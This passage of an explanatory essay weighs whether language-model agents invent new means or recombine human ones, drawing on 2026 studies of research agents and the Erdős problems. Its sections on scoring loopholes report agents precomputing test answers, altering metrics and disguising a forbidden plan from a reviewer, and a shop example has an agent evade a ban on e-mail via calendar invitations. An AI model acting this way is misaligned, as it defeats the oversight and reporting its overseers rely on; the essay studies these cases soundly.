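# Do language-model agents invent new means or recombine known human ones?

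## The dispute, and the question of whom a means is new to

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions, carries them out with tools and uses the results to decide what to do next. Developers connect these agents to web browsers, programming environments and scientific software, and people use them to write code, search the research literature, work on unsolved mathematical problems and look for weaknesses in computer systems. A means is whatever an agent uses to reach its goal, such as a proof technique, a piece of software or a way of approaching a person.

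Researchers disagree about where these means come from. Sceptics hold that agents mostly retrieve and recombine methods that people had already described in the language model's training text. Their opponents point to proofs, designs and attacks for which they know of no earlier human source. The dispute is partly factual, and the facts are hard to establish because the training text is too large for anyone to read. The two sides also mean different things by "new".

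### How a language model becomes an agent

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they collect a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and cut it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. For any stretch of text it gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the probability of a whole text of T tokens is the product of these steps:

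p(x₁ … x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the probability of the real text in the collection as high as possible. To generate text, a program draws the next token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

A model's output need not copy any existing text. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, explains that a model can respond sensibly to a prompt that never occurred in its training text because it treats different-looking contexts as similar and pools what followed them, which statisticians call smoothing. But each probability the model assigns is still an estimate of what people write in similar contexts. This leads to the suspicion that any method a model produces came from people.

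In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers reward the model for completions with some property they want. Human raters often judge the completions, but *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) notes that the reward can also depend on correctness. A model rewarded when a program accepts its proof will drift towards whatever passes the check, including moves that are rare in human writing. Franceschelli and Musolesi are sceptics on the main point, but they allow that fine-tuning can push a model away from the human pattern it otherwise keeps to. No text written after the training cutoff, the date when training ends, enters the model.

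An agent runs the same predictor in a loop. In each round, a program assembles an input from the user's request, the latest result and a summary of earlier steps. The model continues that text, first with a passage of "reasoning" and then with a command, usually short code that calls a tool. The program executes the command and appends the outcome as an observation. When the continuation contains no command, the program returns it as the answer. Many agents can also search the web and store notes between rounds.

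Shalizi thinks the loop changes little, since telling a model to "be an agent" only makes it sample the sort of text that follows a description of an agent. But the loop also gives the model observations, such as a server's error message or the output of a program that no one had run before. These may appear in no human text, and the model's next step depends on them. Much of the dispute is about how far such feedback can lead an agent beyond what people have written.

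### The sceptical arguments

The best-known phrase on the sceptical side, "stochastic parrot", comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, but training text contains only the forms. In their account, a model that learns from this text has no access to meaning, and readers supply the coherence they find in its output. They call a language model a stochastic parrot because it stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data according to probabilities, without reference to meaning.

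"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discusses models such as BERT and GPT-3, mostly in relation to bias and misuse, and it appeared before developers commonly gave models tools. Its argument that these models stitch together sequences of words also bears on invention less directly than the phrase "stochastic parrot" suggests. Stitching produces sequences that no one has written before, so a reader can accept the whole argument and still expect new arrangements of old pieces. The argument would rule out a model that tests its arrangements against the world, but an agent can do that testing with a tool, for example by running code to see whether it fails.

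Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) test the sceptical view experimentally in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. They borrow a distinction from the study of cultural evolution, in which imitation passes on existing skills and innovation produces new ones through contact with a changing world. They grant that imitation yields some novelty. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder reaches a higher one. They claim that language models are powerful tools for imitation, but that striking innovations need causal knowledge that goes beyond the information already acquired.

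In their main experiment, the researchers gave 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five models a goal without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle with no compass, and three objects to choose from. Most people associate a ruler with a compass, but it does not help. A teapot has nothing to do with compasses, but its round base can guide a pencil. A stove is irrelevant. In a control task, the participants had to pick the object that "goes best" with the compass, where the expected answer is the ruler. The researchers asked each model every question six times, once for every order of the options.

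| | Picks the associated object (imitation) | Picks the object that works (innovation) |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Every model did worse on the second task than on the first, while adults did better. GPT-4 trailed the children by about nine points and the adults by about twenty. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, chance could explain the gap with the children but not the gap with the adults. The test item is also a problem because drawing round a cup or a plate is an old household trick. A participant who picks the teapot has found an unusual use for a teapot, but the method is already familiar to people.

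A second line of work by the same group used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain blocks or combinations of blocks are placed on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying things. The language models ChatGPT, PaLM and LaMDA received the children's observations in words and did not find the right principle. Unlike an agent with access to the machine, they could not place blocks themselves.

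These results date from 2023, and developers have since replaced all of the models. The table shows how quickly models were improving even then, with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scoring far below the third expected from guessing and its GPT-4 scoring three in four. A rerun today would be hard to interpret because published tests become training text. Yiu and colleagues noticed that some of the models named the group's own earlier blicket articles as the source of their answers. A high score on the teapot question might now come from a grasp of what round objects can do or from the published paper.

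Gopnik has since co-written a more general statement. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses many facts about supply and demand into one number, and a large model similarly condenses the text that people have produced, with losses. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for a job-application letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi, a co-author, is blunter when writing alone. He compares fear of runaway models to nightmares about library card catalogues, and says that such models offer stored intellect, the formulas and conventions of many traditions, rather than live intelligence. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category error to see large models as developing into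 self-motivated agents.

The 2025 paper predicts that models will be least accurate where a situation is rare in the training data or entirely new. But it concedes that they might reveal patterns across human knowledge that no individual can see, and connections without precedent. This matters for the question of invention because, if it is right, a device that only reorganises human knowledge can still turn up something that no human knew.

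Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws the line elsewhere in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case and predicts the result. Induction extracts a rule from many cases and results. Abduction starts with a surprising result and proposes a cause or a new rule that would explain it. Zahavy grants that language models have mastered induction and are quickly acquiring deduction, but he denies that they can perform abduction, the "jump" from experience to new premises.

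His evidence is the history of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1907 Newton's theory faced no crisis. Experiments had confirmed the equality of inertial and gravitational mass to about one part in a billion, and astronomers attributed the one known anomaly, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein started from a thought experiment. A person in free fall feels no gravity, and a person in a closed box that accelerates through empty space feels what seems like weight. This led him to assume that acceleration and gravity are physically equivalent. Zahavy thinks that a current model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, and that a system searching for contradictions could have flagged the clash between Newton's absolute time and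 the constant speed of light. But he thinks such a model could not choose the new assumptions, because its words have no link to physical sensation. As a remedy, he proposes simulated worlds in which a system can intervene and see what happens.

Zahavy argues from one extraordinary historical case, and very few human scientists would pass his test. He did not try the step on a model. He also limits his proposal to the physical sciences, so it has little bearing on mathematics or software, where most of the contested examples lie. An existing benchmark, ARC-AGI, already tests one half of abduction, as he accepts, since the solver must guess a hidden rule from two to five examples. He thinks such puzzles leave out imagined physical experience. This narrows his claim considerably, from explanatory inference in general to the kind that starts from bodily experience. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann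 (2026) built a separate test of abduction in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, and they still describe models' capacity for it as poorly understood.

In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) take a middle position between the view that models only repeat their training data and the view that they invent. They argue that models extrapolate from patterns in that data, with the prompt directing the extrapolation. On this view, an output can be absent from the training data and still depend on patterns found there.

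### Kinds of novelty

In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden describes three ways of producing new ideas, which make these positions easier to compare. The first is to combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. The second is to explore a conceptual space, meaning the range of possibilities that the rules of a style or discipline allow, and find something no one had noticed. The third is to transform the space by changing its rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Non-Euclidean geometry is the standard example of the third.

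Franceschelli and Musolesi apply the scheme to agents and conclude that they combine and explore but do not transform. They say this even of a striking result, a formula in theoretical physics that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 derived by spotting a pattern in expressions it had simplified. They reason that everything an agent does, including writing itself a new tool, comes from a probabilistic model of human language. This supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because such a model gives some probability, however small, to every possible string, including those that would overturn a field. The limit must therefore lie in how rarely the model produces such strings and in whether anything in the loop recognises them. Boden expected AI to have more trouble judging ideas than generating them, and in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) she held that AI can model all three forms.

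Franceschelli and Musolesi also separate the creativity of a product from that of the steps that led to it. A chef may invent a new way to cut carrots and serve an ordinary stew, and a series of ordinary steps can produce something no one has made before. For agents, this suggests distinguishing recombination, a new arrangement of components that are each already documented, from a new component, an element with no documented human precedent. Most sceptics accept that agents can recombine but doubt that they can invent new components, so a single example of recombination, however impressive, does not resolve that doubt.

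### New to the system, to its designers, to humanity

Boden also distinguishes ideas by whom they are new to. An idea is psychologically novel if it is new to the mind that had it, even if others had it before. It is historically novel if, as far as anyone knows, no one had it before. When a schoolchild works out Pythagoras's theorem alone, the idea is psychologically novel but not historically novel. With agents, it also matters whether a means is new to the people who designed the agent, tested it or had to defend against it. A means that they did not anticipate is an unforeseen means, whether or not others knew of it.

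Suppose a small shop uses an agent to manage deliveries. The owners want staff to read every message to a customer before it goes out, so they give the agent no access to e-mail. It can read the orders and edit the shop's calendar, and its instructions tell it to keep customers informed. When a parcel is late, the agent creates a calendar event, adds the customer as a guest and types an apology into the description. The calendar software then e-mails the customer an invitation containing the apology, which no one on the staff has read.

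Sending messages through calendar invitations was new to the owners, who closed one channel and did not think of the other. It was not new to humanity, since office workers and senders of junk mail do it all the time. We cannot tell from the event whether it was new to the system. The agent may have reproduced a familiar trick from its training text, which may have contained a complaint about junk invitations. It may instead have worked out the possibility from the calendar's manual, found it in a web search or picked it up from a customer's note.

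The evidence needed to establish where an agent got a means depends on the source. If the agent found it through a search or in a note, the logs of its run will show that. If it came from the training text, an investigator needs the text itself or the statistical methods Shalizi mentions, which let people with the right access trace an output back to the documents that shaped it. Outsiders usually have neither the text nor that access.

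If the calendar software instead has a flaw that nobody has reported, and the agent discovers that a malformed event will send mail under the customer's name, the means is new to everyone. This is so even if the agent found it by ordinary trial and error. A means that is new to everyone is normally new to the system too, because a fact nobody had recorded could hardly have been in its training text.

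An agent can produce something new to humanity without surprising its designers. Mathematicians who set an agent to work on an open problem hope for a proof no one has found before, and when they get one, the agent has done what they built it to do.

### Why the first question does not settle the second

The dispute therefore involves two questions. The first is whether agents invent means that are new to humanity, and whether these contain new components or only rearrange old ones. The second is whether an unforeseen means matters for safety even when somebody already knows it. People often treat an answer to the first as an answer to the second, reasoning that if agents only recombine what humans wrote, they will not surprise humans with anything humans cannot handle.

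In the shop, the owners' safeguard failed even if the sceptic is right that every step the agent took was already known to people. If models are cultural technologies, such surprises are, if anything, more likely, because a model then has access to the accumulated methods of millions of people, and a design team knows only a small fraction of those. Conversely, an agent that finds an original proof gives people no reason to fear it unless the ability behind the proof carries over to situations where people are trying to restrain it.

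The first question may still bear on the second. A designer could in principle look up a known means and prepare for it, but could not look up one that no one has described. The argument over whether unforeseen means amount to a qualitative break depends mainly on how much this difference matters when the record is far too large for any team to read. A qualitative break here is a point at which earlier safety methods fail in principle and doing more of the same would not help.

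## How much of what AI research agents design is already in the literature

Machine-learning research is a good field for measuring how much of agents' work is already known. Agents write programs that people can read and compare, a scoring script measures how well each program does, and researchers have published dozens of rival methods for the standard tasks. In 2026 several groups studied how far agents' designs depart from human ones, and most found that agents largely reassemble known techniques. The sceptics would expect that result, but whether it supports their further claim that agents cannot produce new components depends on what the researchers counted as new and how often human researchers produce new components.

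### A method as a list of choices

Comparing code is a poor way to judge how different two methods are, because programmers can write the same algorithm in very different ways, and programs with different central ideas may share most of their lines. *When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) instead splits each task into modules, the stages that data pass through to produce an answer, and lists the options human researchers have used for each. It then describes a method by its choice for each module, leaving out numerical settings and minor differences in code.

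The distance between two methods is the number of modules at which their choices differ. If x_v(m) stands for the choice that method m makes at module v, then

d(m₁, m₂) = the number of modules v where x_v(m₁) ≠ x_v(m₂)

The researchers measure how far an agent's method is from the human literature by its distance to the nearest human method they collected for that task. A distance of zero means that at least one of those human methods makes the same choice at every module.

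Suppose a program must name the species of bird in a photograph. It has four modules, with two known options for each. Humans have designed three methods, and an agent proposes a fourth.

| | Input | Network | Training objective | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human method 1 | whole photo | A | correct species | one model |
| Human method 2 | cropped to the bird | B | correct species | one model |
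| Human method 3 | whole photo | B | species and similarity between photos | average of several models |
| Agent's method | cropped to the bird | B | correct species | average of several models |

The agent's method differs from human method 1 at three modules, from method 2 at one and from method 3 at two. Its distance from the human literature is the smallest of these differences, 1. Each of its choices appears in at least one human method, so it is a pure recombination. Two options at each of four modules give 16 possible designs. The human methods account for three, and an agent could produce the other 13 without any new components.

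A method's distance from the nearest human method does not by itself show whether an agent recombined known parts or invented something. A method that crops the photo, uses network A, trains on species and similarity, and averages several models is two modules from the nearest human method, although all its parts are old. A method that copies human method 1 but uses a training objective nobody has tried is only one module away. Yang and colleagues therefore also record choices that appear in no human method. They add such a choice to a module's options if it fits there, and they class a method that does not fit the modules at all as outside the design space.

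They applied the scheme to six tasks: recognising birds, labelling emotions in text, two problems on networks of linked items and two forecasting problems. They collected 327 human entries, between 24 and 81 per task. Language-model agents summarised the human methods and proposed the modules, and human experts corrected the agents' work until they accepted it. Agents then coded every method, and the experts checked a sample of the codes for the agent-made methods.

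The experiment covered six agents. Three ran in Anthropic's Claude Code with different language models, and the others were OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and MLEvolve, an academic system for machine-learning research. Each agent attempted every task both with and without a folder of reference papers and code, which gives 72 configurations. In each one, the agent had up to 24 hours on a single graphics processor, could submit up to ten successive solutions, and received only a score in return.

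| Distance from the nearest human method | Share of agents' methods |
|---|---|
| No module differs | 45.3% |
| One module differs | 28.4% |
| Two or more modules differ | 23.1% |
| Outside the design space | 3.2% |

Of the agents' methods, 73.7% differed from a human design by at most one module. Among the methods that fitted the design spaces, human researchers had already made 95.3% of the individual choices. An agent matched or beat the best human result in 10 of the 72 configurations, and eight of these were on the emotion task. None of the 23 methods outside the design spaces reached the top quarter of scores for its task.

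MLEvolve's methods differed most from human ones. Only 16.4% were within one module of a human method, compared with 68.1% to 98.8% for the other agents, and more than half differed in at least three modules. MLEvolve also had the worst average ranking in Yang and colleagues' comparison, and on one forecasting task its error was over 80% higher than the best human result. Codex used the same language model, GPT-5.5, but stayed much closer to human designs, so how far an agent departs from them depends heavily on the program around the model. In this comparison, larger departures did not generally bring better results, though on the weather-forecasting task the best agent's method differed from the nearest human one in three modules and beat the best human result.

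The successful designs were, if anything, a little less conventional than the rest. In the best methods from the ten successes, 12.0% of the choices appeared in no human method, compared with 4.7% for agents' methods in general. But ten methods is a small sample, and most of them come from the emotion task, which had the fewest human entries to compare with, so a choice there was more likely to look new.

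The agents made little use of the literature during their runs. Five of the six could search the web, but they looked for existing methods for the task in only 2 of their 60 configurations. When they had the folder of references, they opened 5.4% of them. Yang and colleagues infer that agents work mainly from what their models learned in pretraining. That is the most likely explanation, but a match with a published design cannot prove it, because an agent may reach the same design by trying things and keeping what scores well.

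The 45.3% is also a share of submissions, not of distinct designs. An agent's ten solutions were usually successive drafts, and a typical configuration produced only three or four distinct designs. An agent that submits the same textbook design eight times with different settings therefore adds eight to the count of copies. Most of the human entries, by contrast, had gone through publication, where a referee would ask what was new.

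### Stacked techniques and three exceptions

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 engineering and research tasks. Some required training a model, others speeding up software, solving a puzzle or writing low-level code for graphics processors. Agents started each task from a working but deliberately poor solution, and a program called a verifier scored their final version against that starting point and an expert's solution. Each model attempted every task three times, and Li and colleagues kept its best-scoring attempt at each task, which left 252 solutions.

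Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted each solution into one of eight categories based on its code changes and working notes. The largest category, with 111 solutions (44.0%), consisted of known techniques stacked together. In one case, an agent had to speed up a text-search program. It began with an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, and over more than twenty further rounds added about a dozen standard improvements, such as storing the results of earlier queries.

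The judge could also label a solution a "novel approach" if its core idea lay clearly outside what a competent practitioner would use for the task. Li and colleagues then checked every such label by hand and kept three, or 1.2%:

- GLM-5.2 built a comparator, a circuit that decides which of two numbers is larger, without the spare bits that reversible circuits often use as scratch space. It combined gates that swap bits under the control of another bit with a standard way of writing logical functions.
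- Kimi-K2.7-Code had to predict the next frame of a video. It reorganised the task around optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture is moving, and warped the picture to match.
- LongCat-2.0 looked for the weakest point of an image-recognition network. It found a small set of bits in the layers that rescale signals inside the network, and these bits acted as a chokepoint for the whole.

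Li and colleagues attribute the novelty in each of the three cases to an insight about the particular task that led the agent to use familiar parts in a way that standard approaches do not suggest. They found no new technical primitive, or basic building block, in any of the 252 solutions. In the terms used here, all three cases are recombinations.

How the Kimi solution is labeled depends heavily on what it is compared with. Its idea was outside the usual approach to this benchmark task but well within what people already knew. Video compression has used a related principle for decades, in which the encoder stores how blocks of the last frame have moved and corrects for the remaining differences. None of the three solutions came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, the two highest-scoring models, but with only three cases, that could easily be chance.

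Results were similar in scientific applications of machine learning. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, set four agents to improve on the best published models for 20 benchmarks in fields from genomics to geology. On every benchmark at least one agent succeeded, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the published results by 10.4% on average. The gains came almost entirely from familiar engineering changes, such as adjusting the learning rate or enlarging the network. On a benchmark of Martian surface images, an agent nearly doubled the accuracy of locating cones by replacing the published object detector with another well-known detector that was older. Evidently, agents could improve on the best published result in a field without inventing anything, often because nobody had yet tried the standard methods thoroughly on that problem.

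### Convergence on the same designs

Li and colleagues cite two earlier papers for the same tendency, *AI research agents narrow scientific exploration* by Tang and Yang (2026) and a comparison of search strategies by Antoniades and colleagues (2026). According to their summary, research agents stay close to prior work, and original ideas remain rare even when the search is designed for diversity and novelty.

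In newer experiments, agents' designs clustered around a few approaches. In the six-task comparison by Yang and colleagues, the five most popular designs for each task made up an average of 59.7% of the agents' methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, found something similar among agents that developed training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models. Against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on an approach published in 2023. Against power seeking, 95% used one family of techniques, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

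The conditions of that experiment encouraged convergence. Several agents first surveyed the literature, and the five that then worked on a given failure could read one another's results and copy one another's code. Still, for two of the ten failures they switched to another training approach once it scored better. Chen and colleagues found no link between the breadth of ideas the agents explored and how quickly their scores rose. Convergence looks like a sensible way to raise a score in 48 hours, but it would be a poor way to explore a field, and a research community that relied on such agents might well try fewer things.

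### Loopholes in the scoring

Among the 252 solutions, Li and colleagues counted 16 (6.3%) that exploited some feature of the scoring instead of doing the task, more than five times the number of novel approaches. Eight of the 16 came from GPT-5.5. One task asked for a fast program to compute how many edits separate the two strings in each of a million pairs. An agent worked out how the verifier generated its random test strings, regenerated all million pairs during the warm-up phase, and computed the answers before the clock started. It then looked them up and received full marks.

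Li and colleagues conclude that agents that depart from standard techniques are more likely to find a loophole than a valid new approach. Their counts support this, but partly because they told the judge never to count an exploit of the test as novel, however clever. Reconstructing a random-number generator to predict a test is a known trick, so it would probably count as recombination anyway. But the rule would also have hidden a previously undescribed kind of loophole.

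The rate of gaming varies with the setting. In a pilot, Zhong and colleagues had agents work directly on the original research code for 12 tasks and found severe gaming in five. Agents reported results on a favourable part of the test data, tuned their methods with information from the test set, altered the metric or wrote the final answers into the program. The researchers attribute much of this to the published code, which often lacked a clear metric or a fixed division between training and test data. After they hid the test data and had a separate agent do the scoring, their auditors flagged no cases.

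Chen and colleagues, whose agents also worked under safeguards, confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score through random variation. In other cases, agents imitated the benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer.

These rates have different denominators, and Li and colleagues' figure is probably high for their setting because they kept only the best-scoring of three attempts, which favours any shortcut that earns full marks. Human researchers have used most of these tricks themselves. Each loophole that an agent found in a test was a means that the benchmark designers had not foreseen, but it required no new component.

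### Whether a new component would show up

A finding that agents rarely produce new components is informative only if the measure would have detected them. The design spaces of Yang and colleagues can record a new component either as an added option within a module or as a method outside the space. Added options make up only 4.7% of choices, and only 3.2% of methods fall outside the space, but either figure could overstate or understate how often agents produce new components.

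Most of the 4.7% counted as new could be old, because "new" here means absent from the human methods collected for that task. Only 24 were collected for the emotion task. An option that none of them used may be routine in speech recognition or have appeared in a paper outside the collection.

It may also be too narrow, because the options are broad descriptions. If an agent devised a training objective with an unfamiliar mathematical form, a coder might file it under an existing option that served the same purpose, such as "similarity between photos". The scheme also deliberately leaves out minor code-level differences, and some inventions begin as such differences. An expert who reads the code might notice them, but the experts read only a sample.

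The study of 252 solutions compared each one with the usual technique for its task. Li and colleagues told the judge to choose the ordinary category whenever it was uncertain, because they considered a false claim of novelty worse than a missed one. They then reviewed by hand only the solutions the judge had called novel, so any novel solution it mistook for a standard technique would have stayed in the wrong category. Keeping only the highest-scoring of every three attempts also excluded 504 others, including any that were original but scored badly.

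The tasks gave agents little reason to invent anything. Where the verifier compares a solution with an expert's, an agent can score well by doing what the expert did. Yang and colleagues chose tasks with room for improvement over the published record, so originality could have helped more there. But their agents had at most ten submissions and one processor each. A person with a day to beat the published results would also start with methods known to work.

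All these measures compare an agent's output with a chosen set of human methods, but they cannot show whether a method was in the training text. Another kind of experiment addresses that question by removing the relevant text before training and testing what the model can still do.

### Agents that scored as more novel than people

Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) found the opposite in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, which compared agents with people on ten competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. Participants publish many of their solutions as notebooks, and the researchers collected between 877 and 3,747 notebooks for each competition. They used Boden's distinction and measured historical novelty as difference from these notebooks.

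A search program first finds the notebooks most similar to the solution. GPT-5 then compares the solution with them on six aspects, such as the core algorithm and data representation. An aspect counts as different only if the solution differs from every notebook shown. The solution receives a score from 0, for a variant of an existing solution, to 4, for a fundamentally different approach.

Human notebooks that had reached gold-medal level averaged 0.74 for novelty. Solutions by an agent that ran on GPT-5 averaged 1.42 and scored higher in nine of the ten competitions. Agents on a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.84 and 0.80, which were not statistically distinguishable from the human figure. But only 21.25% of the GPT-5 runs performed well enough for a medal of any colour. Among the human notebooks, the more successful ones were also more novel, averaging 0.74 for gold, 0.52 for silver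 and 0.29 for bronze. The agents showed no comparable pattern.

These results conflict less with the design-space study than they seem to. A score of 1.42 falls between "incremental" (a known strategy with a real change) and "partially novel", which is roughly what one would expect of methods that differ from a human design in one or two modules. In both studies, the agents' methods were close to existing human work. Surprisingly, the people's methods in the Kaggle study were even closer to it.

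The human comparison group explains part of this. People posted the medal-winning notebooks after their competition had closed, when they could study the leaderboard and the solutions others had shared. Copying a winning recipe is normal then, and on two of the ten competitions the gold-level notebooks scored exactly zero. Strong competitors often keep their notebooks private while a competition runs. The notebooks also cover much less than the whole literature. A model that learned in pretraining about a technique published in 2024 can apply it to a competition from 2019, and the solution counts as novel if no participant has posted a notebook that uses it.

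Using GPT-5 as the judge raises a further doubt, though Bhushan and colleagues tested it with some care. Three trained students rated 300 attempts by how much each differed from the agent's earlier attempts in the same run. The rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-5's was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the students agreed with one another to a similar degree. GPT-5 did not favour longer answers, and a comparison with a second model showed no sign that it favoured its own work.

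But those tests concern novelty within a run, which anyone can assess by reading the attempts side by side. The researchers did not check the judge against people on historical novelty, the measure used in the comparison with medallists. That is harder to judge because it requires knowing what other people have done. In a further test, solutions that agents had written for a different competition scored 2.39, higher than any agent scored on its actual task. Bhushan and colleagues read this as a sign that agents' novelty was directed at the problem, since it fell well short of that ceiling. The result also shows that the judge gives high marks for differences that are useless.

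The judge in the 252-solution study had a different weakness. Its instructions gave examples of reframing a problem, and one was turning an attack on a network's stored bits into an analysis of which parameter would make the network collapse. This closely resembles the LongCat solution, one of only three that survived. Li and colleagues had left out a worked example of a novel approach so that the judge would not look for matches to it, but the reframing example may have led it to look for matches anyway.

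### How often people do anything else

The sceptical reading of these numbers depends on how often people repeat earlier designs, which most of the studies don't measure. The finding that 45.3% of agents' methods repeat an earlier design shows a large gap if people rarely do so, but little about agents in particular if people do so nearly as often. Yang and colleagues could test this with their existing data by measuring the distance from each of their 327 human entries to the nearest earlier human method, but they don't report these distances. Li and colleagues could similarly have given the judge the 36 expert solutions to see how many it would rate as novel.

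Chen and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They recruited 28 people with at least a year of technical work in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on one of the failures under study. They had up to eight hours to devise a training method but could not test it. A language-model judge rated the novelty of the methods for two of the failures. The last column below comes from runs in which agents could pursue only ideas that a judge considered novel enough.

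| Failure | Human ideas | Agents' winning method | Agents' winning method when a judge screened for novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36 | 39 | 64 |
| Power seeking | 41 | 42 | 66 |

Without the screening, the agents' winning methods scored about the same as ideas from people who work in the field. The differences, three points and one point, are too small to mean much and come from a single judge's ratings on two topics. The people also had reason to make safe choices, since they had one attempt and knew which benchmarks it would be scored on. Even so, testing the sceptical argument requires this kind of comparison, and the result doesn't support the idea that specialists are markedly more original on the same task.

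A 2015 study by Youn, Strumsky, Bettencourt and Lobo examined United States patent records from 1790 to 2010. The patent office labels inventions with codes for the technologies they involve, so the study treated each invention as a set of codes, much as an agent's method can be treated as a row of choices. It found that inventors kept a steady balance between refining existing combinations and making new ones, while the appearance of new codes slowed greatly. New inventions came largely from combining technologies that already existed.

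If that picture is right, most human invention is also recombination. The analogy is imperfect because each patent code covers a broad class of technology. A patent can contain a new component without needing a new code, just as a new training objective can be counted under an existing module. Nor do the patent figures give a rate comparable to 45.3% or 1.2%. They do show that invention can continue for two centuries with a low rate of new components. For a sceptic, the important difference would then be that people occasionally add a new component and agents never do. A few hundred solutions to benchmark tasks are too few to test this, because such additions are rare even among people.

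### What happens when someone asks for novelty

The agents in most of these experiments were told to raise a score, so the figures describe their default behavior. Two experiments indicate that this default can change.

Zhong and colleagues gave their agents extra instructions for developing research ideas, managing experiments and checking progress at intervals. Claude Opus's average improvement over the published results rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and Codex's from 4.4% to 8.1%. The agents also proposed more varied changes that were more closely related to the scientific problem. Because the instructions were added together, the scores may have risen more because of better experiment management than better ideas.

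Chen and colleagues changed only what counted as an acceptable proposal. Screening for novelty raised the winning methods' novelty scores by about 25 points, as the table shows. The size of that increase is weak evidence, because methods that pass a novelty judge will naturally score high on novelty. The benchmark results are more informative. The screened methods did as well as or better than the others on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve, which shows that the agents could move away from the dominant approach without losing effectiveness there.

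In a separate test, an automated auditor drew the trained models into long conversations. The novel method did much better than the ordinary one against power seeking but worse against sycophancy. In the Kaggle study, Bhushan and colleagues examined 92 attempts that ranked among the most novel and the least successful. In 87% of them, the agent kept refining the approach, typically with no gain. In one run on recognising diseases of cassava leaves, an agent reached the highest possible novelty score and then got the same accuracy on six submissions in a row. This behaviour fits Boden's expectation that AI would find it harder to judge ideas than to generate them.

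## The Erdős problems: telling a found proof from a new one

The Erdős problems, the best-known list of open problems used to test whether a model can produce something new, turned out to include many that someone had already solved. Mathematics seems better suited to this test than machine-learning research, because a checker can accept or reject a proof and a model that solves an open problem should have had no solution to copy. But between October 2025 and January 2026, mathematicians repeatedly found that answers announced by AI companies and users had already appeared in older publications. Researchers have since designed tests in which a model could not have read the answer.

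### What "open" meant

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) published more than 1,500 papers and posed many hundreds of problems, often in number theory and combinatorics, scattered across his writings. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to collect them, where each problem has its own page with a status and a discussion thread. On October 31, 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 as open, according to Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke's chapter in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). Willems (2026), in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counted 1,221 problems on October 17, 2026, with 576 resolved and 645 open. The number of open problems has fallen slowly, even as more are solved, because Bloom keeps adding new ones.

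Some Erdős problems have occupied specialists for decades, while others attracted almost no attention until the website listed them. A problem labeled "open" may already have been solved. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a rule of thumb that the label means at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one.

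A search for an existing solution can fail because the solution does not mention the problem. Marshall Hall published an example in 1947 that disproves problem 707, decades before Erdős posed it. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, and its authors seem not to have known that they had settled an Erdős problem. Sawhney and Sellke report that mathematicians have wasted considerable effort on problems that others had already solved.

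### The record from October 2025 to January 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems that the website marked as open. All ten solutions were already in print, and Sawhney and Sellke describe the work as locating them. They also list ten other problems for which the model found notable partial progress in the literature. But a social-media post by Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, gave the impression that the model had solved the problems itself. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

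It is clear where the proofs came from in this case, because the model's output was a list of references that anyone could look up. The literature search was impressive, since the model found papers that professional mathematicians had missed, but it gives no evidence that the model could produce a proof of its own.

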